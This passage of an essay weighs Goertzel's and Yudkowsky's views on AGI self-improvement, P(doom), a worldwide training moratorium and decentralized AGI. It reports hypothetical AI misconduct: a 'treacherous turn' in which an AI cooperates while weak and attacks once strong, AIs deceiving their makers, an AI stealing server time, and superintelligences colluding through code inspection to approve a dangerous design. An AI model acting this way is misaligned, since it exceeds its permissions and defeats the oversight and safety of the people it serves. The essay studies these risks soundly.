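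Goertzel expects the first gains to come from software. Today's programs waste much of the computing power available to them, and he thinks a human-level AGI could make itself ten to a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its own code. Meanwhile, it would adjust existing chip factories to make chips better suited to AGI, which might bring another hundredfold gain within a year or two. New kinds of hardware could follow. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI also makes its first gains without new factories, by rewriting its software and buying or stealing time on other people's servers.

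Both accounts are weakest where they move from gains in efficiency to gains in intelligence. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would let an AGI think a hundred times faster or run a hundred copies of itself, but in chess, gains of that kind produced only steady progress. Chess is one narrow game, so it is limited evidence about an AGI.

### What language models can do

Goertzel's timetable is for AGI of any design. In 2023 he was sure that the first AGI would not be an LLM, and he used this to argue against pausing LLM development. He wrote that LLMs "utterly lack" the necessary cognitive architecture. He thought they seem general because their training data cover almost everything people do, but that they can't go far beyond those data. In his view, they were strongly limited in how well they could invent things, handle very new situations and sustain long chains of original reasoning. He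 gave the example of an LLM trained only on music from before 1900, which might combine West African rhythms with classical harmony into "some sort of polyrhythmic Mozart" but would never invent jazz. He was almost certain that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still be unable to make sizable creative leaps.

That prediction is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2026. He granted to Shapira that LLMs can, in their own erratic way, do mathematics and "work out new physics theories". He also based his forecast of rapid self-improvement partly on their existing skill in mathematics, programming and engineering. A new theory in physics is more than a modest variation on old texts, so if LLMs can produce one, he was wrong about creative leaps. Yet in the same conversation he called them derivative and said they only recombine their training data in a shallow way. He can hold both views only if he counts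 new theories as recombination, in which case being limited to recombination matters much less than he suggested in 2023.

Goertzel had made an exception for systems so altered that they were no longer just LLMs. He told Shapira that present systems combine LLMs with code interpreters, proof checkers and external memory, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wraps its LLM in some 600,000 lines of other software. But a proof checker can only reject bad ideas, so if such a system has a new mathematical idea, the idea probably came from the LLM, and the exception would not cover it.

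His other claim, that LLMs can't become AGI, is still open. In 2026 he described them as a valuable component of an AGI, an "amazing knowledge oracle" that serves a central reasoning system of a different kind. His best argument is that a brain keeps learning as it thinks, while developers freeze an LLM after training it because further training tends to overwrite what it already knows. Companies work around this with external memory, which he thinks makes sense for selling a product but not for building AGI.

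AI systems built around LLMs write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. So AI is already helping to improve AI, before anything Goertzel would call AGI exists. This fits the gradual path he foresaw in 2010, though he planned to study different systems.

### Learning from early AGIs

In 2010 Goertzel proposed to settle questions about AGI ethics by experiment. Researchers would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. They would use the results to develop a theory of how AGIs behave. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. In 2015 he suggested using AIs below human level to study the "treacherous turn",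 in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Researchers could find out when such turns happen, and whether a close relationship between an AI and its makers prevents them.

Yudkowsky agrees in *AGI Ruin* that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he doubts that the lessons will hold on the first critical try. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked in a far more capable system. He guesses that about half the problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs have begun to deceive their makers. This figure isn't based on data, as he more or less admits. He also expects many problems to appear at once after a sudden gain in ability, leaving no time to solve them one by one.

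Experiments on weak systems are better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. If an early AGI schemes against its makers, they learn something important, but good behavior wouldn't show them whether a more capable AGI would also behave well. Goertzel's plan would therefore be most useful for showing people when to pause.

Goertzel's own experiments have only begun. He told Shapira that his projects had not yet reached the point of giving up capability for the sake of alignment, and that he expected to face that choice from autumn 2026, with OmegaCLAW. He also said that OmegaCLAW is interesting partly because it is connected to the internet, and that a similar system isolated with limited data is less interesting. If the same holds for later systems, researchers will learn the most from experiments on the least contained ones.

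### Six to twelve months

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post pointed out that if a takeoff can't start until an AI is clever enough to rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. Goertzel's plan relies on this kind of warning, but his 2026 timeline leaves too little time for the plan as he described it. He estimated that human-level AGI was about three years away, and perhaps only one. Researchers would then have six to twelve months to study the first real AGIs and agree on a theory, and humanity would have to reach a collective decision in the same period.

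Goertzel said that the rise to superintelligence would take months instead of a week only if the AGI is "a little tentative" about changing itself, as he would be about upgrading his own brain with a soldering iron. But an AGI that is careful not to damage itself will wait only until it is satisfied with a change, even if people are not. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so an AI that chooses to improve slowly is possible but hard to design. Goertzel thinks that developers who "do our job right" will produce an AGI that holds back, though he worries that rivalry between governments would push it to hurry.

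Goertzel considers the interval between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous period. AGIs will then be about as clever as people or slightly more so, many people will be trying to use them for their own ends, and he suspects that an AGI is more likely to go rogue then than later. A quick transition would shorten this period but leave less time to notice that something was wrong. On his timetable, people would have to decide before human-level AGI exists whether to go ahead, using only what they had learned from weaker systems.

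## How likely is doom, and should AI be shut down?

Whether people should go ahead with AGI depends partly on how likely a disaster is. Since 2010, Goertzel's main complaint about Yudkowsky's side has been that they show disaster is possible and then talk as if it were almost certain.

### From possible to almost certain

Goertzel accepted in 2010 that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and said the same of nanotechnology and biotechnology. He rejected only the claim that it probably would, and listed Bostrom among the futurists who also rejected it. By 2015 he was criticizing Bostrom for holding that view, though he conceded that no sentence in Bostrom's book calls extinction probable. He inferred the view from Bostrom's emphasis, for instance from a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" in which Bostrom argues only that doom can't be ruled out. Yudkowsky, by contrast,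 says openly that he expects everyone to die.

Some readers of the 2010 post replied that we should expect disaster by default. They argued that programmers are bad at predicting how complex software will behave in untested situations, so the untested parts nearly always have bugs, and that the part of a self-improving AGI that keeps it from killing people would be untested. This is a reason to expect failures, but most bugs make a program work badly rather than make it very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Other readers said that the danger doesn't have to be probable, since even a 1% chance of extinction would justify great caution. That seems right, but it defends a weaker claim than the one Goertzel attacked.

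The economist Robin Hanson took a position between the two sides in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010). He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But he thought it inevitable that uncontrolled competition would eventually produce creatures whose values differ from ours and who do things we dislike. He could accept this, since our own values differ from our ancestors', and he thought that trying to prevent it with a world government would be riskier. "Unfriendly" AI can therefore mean anything from descendants we would disapprove of to machines that exterminate us, and an argument that the first is likely may give little reason to expect the second.

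Yudkowsky's answer is partly about the burden of proof. He wrote in TIME in 2023 that if people held AGI even to the engineering standards for a bridge, "the entire field would be shut down tomorrow". In *AGI Ruin* he describes young scientists who take on a hard problem optimistically, learn from failure how hard it is, and become pessimistic veterans. Nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, so he thinks AI researchers should adopt that pessimism in advance. He dismisses people who stay optimistic because nobody has proved that things will go wrong.

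If an engineer can't show that a bridge will hold, that is a good reason not to open it, but it doesn't show that the bridge will fall. Yudkowsky can therefore be right that AI's builders carry the burden of proof and still be wrong that doom is nearly certain. Goertzel's complaint counts against that near-certainty but leaves much of the case for caution intact.

Yudkowsky bases his near-certainty of doom on his arguments about training and the first critical try. Goertzel wrote in April 2023 that he had never seen "anything resembling a rational argument" for that near-certainty. That claim is hard to defend, since *AGI Ruin* had appeared ten months earlier. It is also harsher than Goertzel's 2015 view that the arguments had some logical foundation but their supporters exaggerated them. He makes a similar leap in the 2023 article when he says that scenarios in which AGI saves humanity,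 or in which humanity dies out without it, are at least as likely as those in which AGI causes extinction. He gives examples but no reason to think them as likely.

### A number for doom

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. When Shapira asked for his in 2026, Goertzel said that nobody has a rational way to estimate it, but that if pressed he would say "π percent", because pi is a very nice number. He said an estimate below 0.01% might be reasonable but seemed optimistic about geopolitics, because he thinks the chance of doom without AGI is higher than that. He mentioned nuclear weapons, future bioweapons and the people in charge of them.

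Yudkowsky, at the other extreme, wrote in *TIME* that everyone dying is "the obvious thing that would happen" if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances. In *AGI Ruin* he says that nearly all the difficulty is in getting the probability of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that someone who managed that could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort.

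Goertzel is right that nobody can calculate the probability of doom the way an insurer calculates the risk of a fire, but he still has to make a judgment. Shapira pointed out that if civilization had an 80% chance of destroying itself anyway, even a very risky AI could be worth trying, whereas a 10% chance would justify more caution. Goertzel replied that he couldn't put a believable number on this either, and that a number wouldn't change what he does. Yet he also said he would halve the time to every research breakthrough if he could. This makes sense only if he thinks the danger from faster AI is smaller than the danger and suffering it would relieve.

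His stated reason for turning the dial was that his group would reach AGI first anyway, even if everyone worked twice as fast. He would have preferred a dial that sped up only the right projects. Even if he is right that his group would be first, governments and safety researchers outside the laboratories would have half as long to prepare.

### A worldwide ban and a six-month pause

Yudkowsky's TIME article of 29 March 2023 calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down all large clusters of GPUs and track every GPU sold. They would limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit as training methods improved.

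In the best-known passage, on enforcement, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, other countries should be less afraid of a shooting conflict than of a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. Two days later he explained that he meant the allies should destroy the data centre even if its owners threatened nuclear retaliation, not that anyone should use nuclear weapons first. He granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and called his proposal extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal.

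He was responding to a much milder proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments would step in if the laboratories refused to pause. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* adds that the pause would affect very few developers and would not stop AI research in general. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed. Nate Soares was one of them. Yudkowsky thought the pause was better than nothing but did not sign, because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

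### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel's April 2023 article is mainly an answer to the letter, with only a few sentences on Yudkowsky's proposal. He writes that Yudkowsky wants governments to "violently suppress" almost all advanced AI research, and that Yudkowsky suggests bombing the server farms of rogue governments that violate international agreements. The first claim is too broad, because the moratorium covers large training runs and large clusters, so research on small machines could continue. The second makes the proposal sound more conventional than it is, because Yudkowsky would also bomb server farms in countries that had never signed such agreements. Yudkowsky had already objected to the word "violence" on 30 March, arguing that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force is different from violence in the ordinary sense.

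Goertzel bases his case on the philosopher Max More's proactionary principle, which holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable. People who want to restrict a technology should therefore judge its risks by the available science, consider the benefits that would be lost, and keep restrictions in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. Goertzel compares this to free speech in Mindplex's *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4* (2023). He says one may ban shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, but not speech that might indirectly lead someone to break the law. He would act against a language model that demonstrably turned its users into murderous psychopaths, but not against a technology with a complex mix of good and bad effects and "no immediate huge deadly threat".

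This rule is sensible for most technologies because people can see the harm and then respond. It works badly if Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, since people might not survive the first clear demonstration of the danger. The principle also requires an estimate of probability, which Goertzel says nobody can make. If that estimate were high enough, More's own wording would support a ban.

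Goertzel also argues that AGI could protect people from other dangers, for example by designing vaccines against bioweapons, defences against meteors and technologies against climate change. In 2015 he wrote that, as technology advances, fewer people with less specialized knowledge can do more damage, and that nobody should assume defences will keep up. He thought the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high" and the odds of it saving people from terrorists with advanced weapons were "pretty high", though he admitted that these were subjective guesses. The argument shows that stopping AI has its own risks. But AGI would also help people build such weapons, so its net effect on these dangers is uncertain.

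He also warned that China could fairly easily overtake the United States if American companies paused. This is a serious objection to a voluntary pause by Western laboratories, but it has less force against Yudkowsky's plan, which would bind China too and would require the United States to show that it was not seeking an advantage. It is harder to say whether governments could agree on such a plan. Goertzel argued in 2015 that the world already struggles to regulate nuclear weapons, which should be easier to control than AI because they need special materials and have few commercial uses. Yudkowsky is not much more hopeful about the politics.

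Finally, Goertzel said the letter had the wrong target because he thinks LLMs can't become AGI. He argued that pausing them would stop a useful product without stopping a dangerous one, and might even speed up AGI if the engineers moved to better designs. This conflicts somewhat with his argument about the benefits of AGI, since pausing LLMs would do little to delay those benefits if LLMs aren't on the path to AGI. He partly avoids the problem by treating LLMs as possible components of an AGI, but then a pause could also slow the dangerous product.

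### Weighing risk against delay

Goertzel's most forceful argument is that people will die if AGI is delayed. In 2010 he told his critics that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns are "killing my grandma". In 2023 he said that about 130,000 people die of ageing-related diseases each day, and that even a slightly superhuman AGI could greatly reduce that number.

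Goertzel's joke figure, a π percent chance that everyone dies, can be used to illustrate the tradeoff, though not to estimate the real risk. With a world population of 8.2 billion, it amounts to about 258 million expected deaths. Ageing kills about 130,000 people a day, or 47.5 million a year, so in a delay of about 5.4 years, as many people would die of ageing as the delay would save. By this count, only a shorter delay would be worth it.

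| Risk that the delay removes | Expected deaths avoided | Delay that costs as many lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 25 million | 6 months |
| π% | 258 million | 5.4 years |
| 10% | 820 million | 17 years |
| 95% | 7.8 billion | 164 years |

The calculation assumes that the delay removes the whole risk, that AGI would end deaths from ageing at once, and that only people now alive count. The break-even point would fall to 2.7 years if the delay removed only half of the π percent risk, and rise to 10.9 years if AGI prevented only half of the deaths from ageing. It would also rise if narrower AI could do much of the medical work, and Yudkowsky considered exempting AIs trained only on biology from his moratorium. A fixed lag between AGI and the cure would not change the break-even point, because delaying AGI by a year would still delay the cure by a year.

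Goertzel's point about other dangers lowers the figure. If the world without AGI had a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and AGI would remove that risk, the break-even point would drop from 5.4 to 4.6 years. Counting future generations raises it, and can justify a very long delay for even a small reduction in risk. Goertzel quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who said that people may have a 10% chance of dying if we build AGI but will certainly die if we don't. This comparison treats billions of separate deaths, with children and grandchildren left behind, as equivalent to extinction. Goertzel drew the distinction himself in 2015, when he wrote that it matters a great deal to him personally whether a beneficial AGI arrives in 2030 or 2300, but that it may not matter much to society as a whole, a view he didn't find fully convincing.

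Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. About 1.4 billion people would die of ageing in that time, so under the same three assumptions a 30-year moratorium would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 17%. Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger is well above that threshold, and π percent is well below it. The case for a long shutdown therefore depends heavily on the probability of doom, which Goertzel says nobody can estimate.

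### Secrecy and small elites

By 2025 Goertzel was more worried about the fear of AGI than about AGI itself. He warned that fear-mongering would either drive development underground, to "the least scrupulous actors", or lead to regulation that hands control to a small elite. He offered no evidence that this was already happening.

How easily developers could work in secret depends on how much computing AGI needs. If it takes enormous data centres, governments have a good chance of finding them. If it can run on ordinary machines, as Goertzel hopes his own systems eventually will, a ban would be much harder to enforce, but many more people could also build a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky accepts part of this in *AGI Ruin*, where he says restraint by the leading developers only buys time unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere.

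The worry about elites applies more clearly to Bostrom's book than to the *TIME* proposal. Bostrom had suggested that an international project to build superintelligence might need to isolate its scientists from the rest of the world, and could in principle employ just one. In the 2015 article, Goertzel quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called this "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few. The *TIME* proposal would forbid even governments and their chosen experts to build such systems, though the countries enforcing it would still gain a great deal of power over the others.

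### Many AGIs instead of one

Goertzel's alternative, which he recommends as the safer course, is open-source AGI running on a worldwide network of computers with no central owner. He has a professional interest in this approach, since he founded and leads SingularityNET, which builds such a platform. That interest is relevant when weighing his recommendation, but it is no reason to dismiss his arguments.

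Goertzel argues that an AGI is less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of different people help develop and govern it than if a single company or army builds it. He adds that open-source software is often safer than closed software for similar reasons. The comparison works for accidental flaws, which many readers of the code can find and fix, but not for deliberate misuse. Goertzel admitted in 2015 that people could use open AGI code to build "killer robots or evil superintelligence". In 2010 he had listed pausing AGI development as something humanity might choose after studying early systems. A successful decentralized network could make a pause very difficult, because a network that nobody controls would be hard to switch off.

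Cheap open models can help attackers even before anyone builds AGI. The owner of a closed model can't fully prevent misuse but can cut off a customer, whereas nobody can take back an open model that others have copied. Even if defenders can cope with attackers who use present models, they may not be able to cope with those who have AGI.

Goertzel told Shapira that in the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence, the realistic choice is between many groups in every country having their own AGIs and a few leaders, such as Trump, Xi and Putin, having one each. He thinks a benevolent world government is not a realistic option. His distrust of those few leaders is reasonable, but giving everyone AGI would also give it to people who are worse.

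Goertzel expects that once there are many superintelligences, they will form a "mindplex", something between a single mind and a society. Yudkowsky invented the word for him, probably on the SL4 list. People have to communicate through slow channels such as speech and email, but AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly. Goertzel thinks they would cooperate because agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that compete and keep secrets.

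Yudkowsky also expects superintelligences to cooperate, but in deals that leave humans out. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that they could make these deals reliable by examining one another's code, which humans can't do. In his example, one AI secretly wants staples and designs a machine, and another secretly wants paperclips and has to check the design. The second AI approves a dangerous design in return for half the universe.

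Goertzel's argument about efficiency doesn't answer this, because it gives the AIs a reason to work with one another but not to include people who have little to contribute. A better reply would be that if even a few of the superintelligences cared about humans, they could insist on human survival as part of any deal, and that a varied population seems more likely to include an AI that cares than a single system is to care. But people would still have to build at least one powerful AI that cared about them, which Yudkowsky thinks they don't know how to do. Goertzel told Shapira that a mindplex could be malevolent, and his optimism about it rests on the AIs caring about humans from the start. In 2015 he said it was "open to debate" whether many AGIs would prevent disasters better than one, though he guessed that they would.

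His earlier "AGI Nanny" would concentrate power instead. In the 2015 article he describes it as lasting only while more advanced AGI emerged at a measured pace. He admits that it would in a sense be a "police state", though he hopes it would be a compassionate one that also abolished scarcity. Yet on the same page he objects to using a global police state run by humans to stop technology. The Nanny is close to Yudkowsky's pivotal act, since both require an AI strong enough to stop everyone else and safe enough to be trusted with that power. Goertzel thought something like the Nanny might emerge partly by itself, from people using AI to watch one another across the internet.
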